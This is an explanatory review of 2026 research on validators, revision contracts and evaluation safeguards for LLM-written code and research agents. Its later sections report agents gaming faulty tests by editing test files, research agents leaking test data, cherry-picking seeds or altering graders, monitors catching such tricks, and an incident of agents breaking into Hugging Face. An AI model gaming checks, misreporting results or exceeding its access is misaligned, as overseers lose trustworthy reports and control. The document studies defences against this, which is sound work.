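If a program calls paid services, a revision can also waste money, even when the program's output is exactly right. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) studied scripts that a model writes to generate images and other media. When a script fails partway through, the model rewrites it and the harness runs it again, reusing the saved results of calls that already succeeded.

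In one case, a script had paid for three images when the fourth request failed. The model's repair moved the image request into a separate helper function, an ordinary way to tidy code. The repaired script made the same requests in the same order and passed all thirteen rules of the static checker, which examines a script without running it. But the harness identifies a finished call by its place in the code, so after the move it would have treated the three finished images as new work and paid for them again.

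Jiang and colleagues add three checks to prevent this:

- Before the script runs, a gate confirms that every call already paid for is still in its place and has the same form.
- During the run, the harness compares a hash of each request with the saved one. If the model has changed the prompt for a finished image, the run stops instead of returning the old image as if it were new.
- A ledger flags a request that the same part of the script has already paid for, such as when a longer loop repeats it.

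The gate stopped the repair with the helper function before any money was spent, but it left the job unfinished. The workflow engine Temporal completed the same repair, but needed seven calls in total, whereas the contract had stopped after four. Jiang and colleagues prove that their gate can't avoid such refusals altogether. A scheme that identifies a call only by what is visible around it, and still recognizes the call after it moves, will sometimes confuse two similar calls and return the wrong result.

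In a larger test, 26 repaired scripts had earlier calls to reuse. The gate admitted 22 of them, and those 22 scripts reused 258 results without repeating a call. Telling the model which calls it must leave alone helps. With a list of the protected calls, 8 of 12 final repairs passed the gate, compared with 3 of 12 with only the error message.

The saving depends on whether the calls run in parallel. When six images were requested in parallel and one failed, the contract needed seven paid calls, while a full rerun needed twelve. When the calls ran one after another, Temporal's standard recovery cost no more than the contract.

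The guarantee assumes that every outside effect goes through the harness and that the saved records survive. Even then, a crash can happen after the provider finishes an image but before the harness saves it. By default, the harness then stops and waits for a person to find out what happened. If that person wrongly decides that the call never completed, retrying it means paying for the image twice.

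## Are the validators themselves right?

A repair loop moves an agent's work toward what the validator accepts, so it helps only as far as the validator is right. Models increasingly write the validators too, and someone has to test these before relying on their results. SpecHarness tested each validator by running it on prepared cases, though how much such a test proves depends on which cases it includes.

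### Four kinds of test case

A thorough test runs the validator on four kinds of output, shown here for the square-root function in roots.py.

| Output | Right verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Reject | The file as it was before the agent began |
| Broken outputs | Reject | A function that returns −3 for 9 |
| Reference solution | Accept | A function that calls the built-in square root |
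| Valid alternatives | Accept | A function that closes in on the root by repeated halving |

A validator that accepts the starting state would pass before the agent had done anything. One that accepts broken outputs checks too little, and one that rejects the reference solution fails work known to be good. One that rejects valid alternatives requires more than the contract does, as did the test that compared every answer with a stored root digit for digit.

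If the test includes no valid alternatives to the reference solution, it favours validators that are too strict. Suppose someone adds a needless condition to a validator, and the reference happens to meet it. The validator still accepts the reference and rejects every broken output it rejected before, and perhaps a few more, so its score stays the same or rises. At the extreme, a validator that accepts only exact copies of the reference gets a perfect score, but then rejects almost every valid solution.

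Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, built most of this test into a procedure that generates tasks for agents that operate a computer through the screen. Four different language models work in sequence. One writes the instruction, another creates the starting files, and a third writes the validator. The fourth constructs a successful result and several near misses, usually by changing a value, skipping a step or leaving one half done. An ordinary program then runs the validator e, which returns a score from 0 to 1, and requires

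e(starting state) = 0

e(successful result) = 1

e(near miss) < 1 for every near miss

If any condition fails, the model that wrote the validator receives the evidence and rewrites the validator, and the fourth model makes new results to test it on. After two failed repairs, the procedure discards the task.

In one task, the agent opens an employee's timesheet, enters the formula =B5\*C5\*24 in cell D5, formats the result to show two decimal places and saves the file. The validator gave the untouched timesheet 0 and the correct one 1. It gave 0.5 to two timesheets that each met only one of the two requirements.

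A separate probe changed two unrelated cells in the correct timesheet, which should still score 1. This shows that the validator ignores the rest of the sheet, but not that it accepts other correct ways of doing the task. For example, spreadsheets store the display format as a code, and both 0.00 and #,##0.00 show two decimal places. A validator that accepted only 0.00 could satisfy every condition and pass the probe, but still reject a correct timesheet that used #,##0.00.

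### Validators written by coding agents

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents write validators that accept correct programs and reject incorrect ones. The benchmark has 291 tasks from 13 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent gets one written requirement, the project's code and a reference implementation, and is told to treat the requirement as the standard. It then writes the checks and the inputs to run them on.

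One requirement comes from astropy, a library for astronomers. A function must raise an error of a certain type if it receives anything other than None, a string or a description of a cosmology. To test validators for requirements like this, the researchers built wrong programs in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 split each feature's documentation into requirements that a program can violate one at a time.
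2. For each requirement, it wrote a version of the program that violated only that one, along with inputs that reveal the difference. The altered astropy function lets numbers through.
3. The researchers kept a version only if it passed the project's own tests and behaved differently from the original on the revealing inputs.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol judged, by a majority of three votes, whether the difference was a real violation and whether every other requirement still held.

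The same programs also serve as valid alternatives. A program that violates one requirement still satisfies the neighbouring ones, so the validators for those should accept it. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks, and their agreed verdict matched the pipeline's on 98% of them.

| Agent | Failed to reject the violating version | Rejected a valid version | Judged every version correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
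| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.2% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 34.7% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33.3% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 | 25.8% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

Even the best agents got more than a third of the tasks wrong. The tasks are hard because every violation in them is one that the project's own tests missed, so agents would probably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs.

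In the table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores almost 8 points higher than GLM-5.3 on violations caught, but it also rejected more valid programs, and the two judged about the same share of tasks correctly. A test without valid programs would have shown only the difference in violations caught. On a subset of 100 tasks, Zhong and colleagues report that 75 validators across all four agents rejected at least one valid program. Only 23 of these rejected the reference itself, so testing on the reference alone would have missed the fault in the other 52.

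However, the valid alternatives do break requirements other than the one under test. Suppose a function must reject numbers and must also recognise a preset name. The benchmark counts a validator for the first requirement as wrong if it fails a program for breaking the second. A contract that covers the whole feature should reject that program anyway, so the benchmark may overstate the practical harm of these rejections. It also tries only a limited number of programs per task, so it may have missed faults in some validators.

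### Checks copied from the code

Zhong and colleagues suspected that the agents fitted their checks to the reference implementation instead of the requirement. To test this, they reran the 100 tasks with the violating version as the reference. The agent did not know in either arrangement whether the reference was right. The first figure in each cell is for the correct reference and the second is for the violating one.

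| Agent | Rejected the violating version | Rejected the correct original | Judged every version correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% → 78% | 4% → 29% | 65% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% → 33% | 4% → 31% | 52% → 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% → 67% | 15% → 41% | 52% → 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 75% → 44% | 0% → 12% | 68% → 39% |

When an agent's checks failed on the program it had been given, it had to decide whether the checks or the program was wrong. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 nearly always decided the checks were wrong, so their validators often accepted the violation. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always decided the program was wrong. Their validators still caught violations, but they also enforced conditions that were not in the requirement and rejected the correct original program far more often than before.

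This is stronger evidence of copying than the main results, because the original satisfies every requirement and nobody could have a good reason to reject it. It also matters in ordinary practice, because an agent that writes its tests from existing code can turn the code's bugs into requirements.

An agent may miss a violation because its inputs never trigger it or because its checks are too weak to detect it. To separate these causes, the researchers substituted inputs known to reveal the violation. This fixed about two thirds of GPT-5.6 Sol's misses and half of GLM-5.3's, but roughly three quarters of Claude Opus 5's and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's misses remained.

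A check can be too weak to catch a violation on any input. For example, one requirement from the charting library seaborn says that a method must return a copy of a plot and leave the original unchanged. The violating version returns a copy but also alters the original, so a check that only confirms that the result is a new object will always pass it. Poor inputs explain at most 42% of any agent's failures, and the rest come from the checks.

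### Models trained to write contracts

If models write poor checks when prompted, training might help. Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, trained five open models to write a contract for a programming problem before any code exists. Each contract lists the program's interface, preconditions, postconditions and invariants, which are conditions that stay true during the computation. Every clause has an expression in a form that software can read and a description in words. The researchers sort the defects into four categories:

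- **Incorrect** clauses contradict the task or add a restriction it doesn't contain.
- **Vague** clauses are too imprecise to use, for example because they require a "correct result" without defining it.
- **Missing** clauses leave an important requirement out of the contract.
- **Mismatched** clauses have an expression and a description that differ. In one contract, the description correctly covered every contiguous stretch of a sequence, while the expression computed the quantity only once. The code that followed was wrong as well.

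The training set had 2,056 contracts, which GPT-4o-mini drafted and two of the researchers reviewed. The test set had 1,007 contest problems. The original, untrained model wrote the code in every condition, with one attempt per problem. The table shows how many programs passed all their tests.

| Model | No contract | Contract by the untrained model | Contract by the trained model | Trained model, with repair |
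|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 147 | 157 | 168 | 180 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 181 | 188 | 206 | 212 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 157 | 160 | 167 | 178 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 159 | 163 | 171 | 175 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 198 | 199 | 207 | 213 |

Every model improved at every stage, but the whole procedure gained only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and the best result left 79% of the problems unsolved. The contract was only guidance in the prompt, and no program enforced it. The experiment therefore shows that writing down the conditions helps a little with writing the code, but it doesn't show that these contracts would make good validators.

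Two reviewers judged only 17% to 42% of the contracts correct, depending on the model, even after training and repair. In the repair stage, the trained model checks each contract against the task and rewrites it if it finds a defect. Across the five models, repair turned 112 failed programs into passing ones and 73 passing programs into failures. All five models had a net gain, but no single model's gain was large enough to rule out chance (sign test, p > 0.1 in each case).

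Checking is the weak step. Of the contracts that Qwen3.5-27B flagged, 58% needed repair, and it caught 62% of all those that did. Since 48% of all the contracts needed repair, a flagged contract was only slightly more likely to need it than one picked at random. The same model wrote and checked the contracts, which makes shared errors likely. The researchers' assessments are also hard to reconcile. They judged that 526 of this model's 1,007 contracts needed no repair at the start, but classed only 426 as correct at the end. Either repair spoiled more contracts than it fixed, or the second assessment was stricter.

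It is unclear whether better contracts lead to better code. With Qwen3.5-27B, 31% of programs passed when the contract was correct and 14% when it was defective, and correct contracts had the highest pass rate for all five models. But an easy problem makes both the contract and the program easier to get right, and Gidey and colleagues describe the link as an association. The totals suggest that difficulty explains much of it. If correct contracts had caused the whole difference, they would account for about 70 extra passes among those 426 problems. The full procedure produced only 15 more passes than using no contract, so this could be true only if defective contracts prevented almost as many passes as correct ones added.

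### Tests that people wrote

People write faulty tests too. Most of the tests for the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified are ones that developers wrote for their own fixes. Three experts had independently reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

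In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced implementation details that the issue didn't specify. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't in the description. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three because the developers had fixed all three together. A further 5.1% had other problems. The developers' own fix passes such tests, so running them on that fix would not expose the flaw.

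The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, where faulty tests should be most common. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not examine 362 of the benchmark's problems. Some of the 26 issues that all 175 systems in Iyengar's data failed may therefore have tests that reject correct answers.

An over-strict test can also favour a model that has memorised the reference solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly request. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release history.

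OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in which OpenAI announced the withdrawal, estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the tasks the filter hadn't flagged, so the true number could be higher.

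Some of these tests were too weak rather than too strict, and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all the public tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. Leading models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, a model with that score must pass at least a third of the broken ones, because the tests miss faults or because the model guesses or has memorized what the tests require.

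### When honest work cannot pass

A faulty test creates a harder problem in a contract than in a benchmark, because the agent is told to keep working until it passes the test. If the test rejects every honest solution, the agent can use up its attempts, report the conflict or game the test. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, studied this choice with eight models from five companies, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's post-mortem lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the July 2026 incident in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

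The agents worked on nine contest problems with known defects in their tests. Most of the checkers accepted only one stored answer, even though the problem allowed several. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of five conditions, for 360 runs per condition. A run counted as gaming if the agent changed the test files or fitted its answer to particular tests instead of solving the problem.

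Some of the agents that changed the test files had also solved the problem correctly. The last column leaves those runs out, using the study's audit of these edits.

| What the agent had | Gamed the tests | Excluding test edits that came with a right solution |
|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 23.6% | 15.3% |
| A short instruction not to game the tests | 16.9% | 7.8% |
| A tool for reporting problems to a human reviewer | 15.0% | 10.6% |
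| A written policy against gaming | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| The reporting tool and the policy | 5.3% | 3.6% |

The odds of gaming the tests were 2.1 times lower with the tool than with the task alone, 4.1 times lower with the policy, and 9.2 times lower with both (95% interval 5.0 to 16.8). With both, only the two Gemini models, out of eight models tested, still gamed the tests.

Which column matters depends on the contract. If the contract forbids editing the tests, as the one for roots.py does, every edit is a violation, and a person has to check separately whether the work is right. For a user who only wants a working program, the last column is a better measure of the harm. There, the tool added little to the policy, with 13 runs against 17.

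The tool didn't lead agents to give up. Agents produced correct solutions in 50.6% of runs with the task alone and 52.5% with both measures, although the study could have missed a change of several percentage points. Gomez measured this with new validators because the original tests had failed many correct solutions. Across the four main conditions, 31% of runs passed the original tests, not counting passes gained by tampering, and 52% passed the new validators.

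Claude Fable 5 wrote those validators from the problem statements alone. GLM-5.2, which took no other part in the study, independently did the same, and the two sets of rules showed no genuine disagreement in 424 disputed runs. Unlike the agents in SpecGuardBench, these models had no implementation to copy. That may be why they did better, but contest problems are also specified much more exactly than most software.

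The evidence for the reporting tool is still narrow. Nine problems from one source can't represent faulty tests in general, and the rate of gaming when agents were given only the task ranged from 2.5% on one problem to 77.5% on another. An analysis that allows more cautiously for this variation estimates that the odds of gaming fell by a factor of 5.6, with an interval from 2.1 to 14.6. The study excluded six other models because they gamed the tests in less than 8% of their initial runs, so the 23.6% figure describes models already prone to gaming. The prompts also differed in more than whether they offered the tool. They told agents that reporting is always preferable to gaming, and only the combined version said that an agent must escalate when the task conflicts with the policy.

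Every agent could have mentioned the defect in its submitted answer, but few did. A monitor that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments found complaints about the tests in 44% of all runs, but only 12% of submitted answers contained them. Agents with only the reporting tool used it in 16% of runs, and agents that also had the policy used it in 26%. Of the 154 reports they filed, 153 named the actual defect. In 73 of the 720 runs with the tool, a report identified a defect that the monitor had missed. The contract's owner can use such a report to repair the validator, which more attempts by the agent would not fix.

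## Does a contract over evaluation make a finding true?

A research agent both builds something and measures it. For example, it might write a new sales forecasting program, compare it with the old one and report that the new one is better. The product is the report, so acceptance tests that check only whether the program runs and the report is complete would leave its main claim untested. The contract must also cover the measurement, but even then the agent can meet every term and report something false.

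### Terms to fix before the first run

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a project of Meta's FAIR laboratory, catalogues ways that research agents raise a score without doing the research. Several of these ways show why a contract needs particular terms.

| Term of the contract | What an agent may do without it |
|---|---|
| Data split: which data the agent may learn from, and which only test the result | Add the test data to the training data, repeated up to ten times |
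| Metric: exactly how to calculate the score | Swap the required evaluation model for a smaller one |
| Runs: how many, and how to combine them | Report only the luckiest random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) |
| Exclusions: which results to leave out, and why | Report the best saved version of a model instead of the required final one |
| Evaluator: who may edit it | Change the grader so that it keeps the best seed instead of the average |

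Reading the agent's log afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing these tricks. The same researchers collected 169 logs with at least one trick in each. In 128 of them, a language model had inserted the tricks into a real run. The median log had 264 commands, one of which was a trick. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the tricks on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were tricks. Because every log contained a trick, these figures don't show how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest agent's commands.

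Researchers who study agents have started to hold themselves to similar terms. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the command that starts an experiment runs only if the protocol matches the committed version byte for byte. The protocol also states which result would count as support. One part of the experiment failed four times, and before the fifth attempt the researchers wrote down that another failure would count as missing data. It failed again, and they recorded it as missing. The rule would have been stronger if they had written it before the first attempt, but it did stop them from trying until something worked.

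*Where Reliability Lives* (2026) fixed its rules for discarding runs before the experiment software was written. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), automated tests confirm that each version of the experiment differs from its reference version only in the respect the protocol declares. A contract can still allow new ideas to be tested after the results are in. *Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) fixed its data splits, metrics and main comparisons in advance, then added four analyses, labelled them as decided after seeing results, and did not pool them with the planned ones.

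### Twenty worthless variants

Suppose the shop owner asks an agent for a rule that predicts her busy weeks. The agent tries 20 rules, based on the weather, football fixtures and so on, and none of them has any real value. The contract fixes the data, the metric and a 5% significance threshold, which means that a worthless rule passes one time in twenty. It does not limit the number of rules. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one worthless rule passes is

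1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The agent can then report that rule as a discovery. Each of the 20 tests used the right data and threshold, so a validator that checked them one at a time would pass them all.

Three changes to the contract would reduce the risk, each at a price.

| Added term | Chance of a false finding | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | |
| At most three attempts | 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% | If one of the 20 rules did work, three picked at random would include it only 15% of the time |
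| A threshold of 5% / 20 = 0.25% for each test | 1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9% | A real effect that the test would have detected 80% of the time now passes about 41% of the time |
| One final test of the best rule, at 5%, on fresh data | At most 5% | The owner must set aside data that the search never touches |

The 64% figure depends on the tests being independent. If the 20 rules were close copies, they would tend to pass or fail together, and the figure would fall towards 5%. The corrected threshold holds without independence, because the chance that at least one of the 20 tests passes can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, 20 × 0.25% = 5%.

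Like any held-out test, the fresh test works only once. If the agent can return to its search after a failure and submit another rule, the risk is back to 64% after 20 final tests. The corrected threshold depends on counting every attempt, including those the agent abandoned. The harness therefore has to run and log every test itself, because an agent that can run tests privately can leave them out of the count.

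Researchers face the same problem when they look at the data more than once. Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, plans a trial of agents that check banks' credit models. If the plan allows one extension, and so two looks at the data, both must use 97.5% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95%.

Controlling the rate of false alarms doesn't settle whether a given finding is true. Suppose 100 agents follow their contracts exactly, each testing one idea without trying variants, and 10 of the ideas work. If a test detects a working idea 80% of the time and wrongly passes a failing one 5% of the time, the agents will report about 8 true findings and 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false ones. More than a third of the reported findings are then false. The share depends on how many of the ideas work, which no contract can control.

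### What a reviewer cannot see in the output

A report of one significant result looks the same whether the agent tried one rule or twenty. Waks and Glocker (2026) make this argument more generally in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*. A finished study that lacks a certain file is ineligible under a contract that requires the file, but eligible under one that makes it optional. A reviewer who sees only the study sees the same material in both cases and has no basis for different verdicts. A more capable reviewer would do no better, because only the contract specifies whether the file is required.

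Their remedy is a "study contract", which a person approves before the work begins:

C = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π)

Q is the question and the scope of the claim, D the data, A the alternatives to compare, and M the metrics and decision rules. R lists the expected runs, O the evidence the study must produce, and H the approvals. Π specifies which changes the agent may make as it learns. The agent can propose revisions but not approve them.

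The list of runs keeps failed runs from being left out of the record. If the contract calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24, and a retry counts as another attempt at the same run. If the 20 successful runs average 80% and the contract scores a failed run as zero, the overall average is 67%. Another contract might treat failures differently, but it must set that rule before anyone knows which runs failed.

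Waks and Glocker's system depends on protecting the approved contract, the approval records and the checker's own rules. It treats the agent's transcript, account of the work and claim to have finished as untrusted. They also assume that the system collects its observations through a path the agent can't rewrite. If that assumption is wrong, the records can be intact and still describe something that never happened.

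An experiment on what reviewers miss used eight small study packages and a faulty copy of each. A deterministic checker compared each package with its approved contract, blocked all eight faulty copies and passed all eight originals. Eighteen commercial language models then judged the packages one at a time, without the contract.

| Fault | Models that flagged it, of 18 |
|---|---|
| The program doesn't match the approved plan | 18 |
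| The methods compared had unequal budgets | 17 |
| The claim is broader than the evidence | 17 |
| The files for repeating the study are incomplete | 17 |
| The study ran a different workload from the approved one | 16 |
| A file doesn't match its recorded hash | 16 |
| The data split was never declared | 2 |
| A required results file is missing | 1 |

The first six faults leave a contradiction inside the package, and the models nearly always noticed it. The last two only leave something missing. This fits the argument about identical material, but the comparison was uneven, as Waks and Glocker stress. The checker had the contract and a rule written for each fault, and Waks and Glocker wrote both the faults and the rules. The prompt also told the models that absence of evidence is not evidence of a defect, and that they should abstain if they lacked information. In the 40 cases where a model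 flagged nothing, it abstained 32 times and returned no usable verdict 8 times, so no model called a faulty study clean. The test therefore can't show whether a model with the contract would do worse than the checker.

Their software also implements only part of the design. In one audit, the software refused 11 of 14 unauthorized changes. The audit never reached the other three, so they recorded it as not passed. The gate meant to stop unsupported claims from being published is a prototype.

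They also write that eligibility under a contract does not show whether a result is true. A person can approve a biased dataset or a weak comparison, and an agent that follows the plan exactly will reproduce the flaw. If developers reward agents for eligible claims, agents may learn to propose studies so narrow that they are easy to complete and worth little.

### How far real systems enforce their terms

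Enforcement ranges from isolated machines to instructions in a prompt. *Aligning Autoresearch* describes one of the stricter setups, in which an agent creates benchmarks for other agents. The harness hashes the source material it supplies and makes it read-only. The agent can write only to its own directory, and it can't run its benchmark or start the models that will attempt or judge it. When the agent finishes, the harness freezes and hashes the submission. Grading runs in a separate container, and no model attempts the benchmark until the agent's reference solution has scored at least 0.9 on the real grader.

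These measures protect the procedure, but the agent still writes the tasks, the grading criteria and the reference solution. A score of 0.9 shows only that the agent's solution agrees with criteria the agent wrote. In one case, the agent cited a chapter of a textbook, but the file it had saved was a university's home page. A hash would have confirmed only that nobody had altered the home page. A language-model judge found the error by reading the file. Li, Jin and colleagues used the same model, Muse Spark 1.1, as the author of the benchmarks, one of the models attempting them and all of the judges, which makes shared blind spots likely. They reduce the risk by also testing the benchmarks on two models that played no part in creating them.

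*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Sakana AI. One agent writes a contract for each idea, with a hypothesis, a plan and a rubric of requirements for the experiment. Another agent carries out the contract within a fixed number of evaluations. The harness marks the contract complete if an attempt passes the whole rubric. It decides separately whether to replace the current best program, and does so only if the new one is correct and has a strictly higher score.

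An idea that fails to raise the score can therefore complete its contract, so an agent doesn't need a success to finish its work. A program can also become the new best without passing the rubric, in which case the higher score is not evidence for the hypothesis.

The "strictly higher" requirement is also easy to meet by chance when scores are noisy. If 20 new programs were exactly as good as the current one and each score varied independently by chance, at least one would beat it 20 times out of 21. To guard against this, the system has an optional final evaluation that tests the chosen program after the search. When agents draft the task, a language-model judge checks that this evaluation uses different data. Without the final evaluation, the reported score may come from the same data that the search used to pick the winner. The system also runs further experiments that remove one innovation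 at a time, and it can repeat each comparison with several seeds.

*Auto-Alpha* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has much looser terms for its agents, which search for formulas that rank Chinese stocks by expected return. Some of the rules against editing the evaluator are instructions in the prompt, and the researchers warn that these are not a security sandbox. The prompt also sets the limit on iterations, which is not a strict count of backtests (tests on past prices). A person confirms each formula that enters the library, but the software doesn't require proof that the formula passed every check.

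The problem of the 20 variants remains, on a larger scale. After an initial stage, the agents produced 420 implementations, of which 69 reached the required ratio of return to risk and 62 were selected. The agents must have run more than 420 backtests, since a single implementation can go through several versions (one had six), but nobody can calculate a corrected threshold without a full count. A portfolio built from the library would have earned 16.81% a year from 2020 to November 2026, while a Chinese share index rose 1.71% a year. However, the agents had developed the formulas on price histories that included those years. Cai and colleagues therefore call the result retrospective and say that a proper assessment needs data kept out of the search.

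The bank study has a detailed contract for its agent, with limits of 300 seconds, 16 tool calls and five dollars per run. But the published package contains no agent, and Ahmadi Achachlouei states that "nothing in the pack enforces the contract". It is useful for testing the evaluation before any agent uses it. One scripted stand-in for an agent only repeated the faults that the bank's ordinary tests had already reported. It found three of five faults by a simple count, but none by the study's rules, which count only the two faults that the ordinary tests had missed.

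The rules also count a missing answer as a miss. If an agent finds one of two faults and returns an unusable reply on the other, its miss rate is 50%. Dropping the unusable reply would make it zero. Earlier versions of the evaluation dropped such replies and still passed all 62 of their own checks. An even earlier version passed all 41 of its checks, although one comparison never ran the program it was supposed to test.

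### When the scoring rule is wrong

Brain Researcher, a system for analysing brain scans, comes closest to a contract over a whole line of research. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a researcher can fix the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success on a "commitment card", which the system seals with a hash before any analysis runs. Software checks each tool call against its specification before the call runs, and a review afterwards classifies each claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

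In a study of cocaine use, the review stopped the system from treating an exploratory screen of 70 combinations as a confirmed finding. No effect in the screen survived correction for the number of tests. If none of the 70 effects was real, an uncorrected 5% threshold would still have produced 3.5 false positives on average.

The automated review missed a simpler error. Researchers studying schizophrenia had predicted that differences between patients and healthy people would be larger for connections between brain networks than for those within them. The agent counted every significant result as support, including results in the opposite direction, so the prediction seemed to hold almost everywhere. A person found the mistake by reading the code and the results. After correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the prediction. These were all the comparisons that used two standard measures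 of correlation. The other 12 used two other measures of dependence.

The team then added a check on direction. The improved review accepted none of 16 invalid test cases, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 19%. The team also assembled the cases after discovering the mistake, so the result is weak evidence that the review would catch new kinds of error.

Brain Researcher also shows the difference between freezing an analysis and testing it on fresh data. In one project it tried 116 ways of predicting people's cognitive scores from brain connectivity. A researcher then froze one method, whose predictions had a median correlation of 0.33 with the real scores, compared with 0.24 for a reconstruction of a published method. Freezing the method prevented further tuning, but the comparison used the same people as the search.

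Another project did use new data. A broad search through a model of how the brain responds to sound suggested that the model's later layers represent speech and tool sounds more similarly than its early layers do. The researcher froze that prediction before the system tested it on three new sets of 48 sounds, and it held in 11 of 12 comparisons. The system then tested it on four previously unused collections of recordings. Three showed the same pattern, but the result was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.396), so it is uncertain whether the finding extends beyond the original collections.
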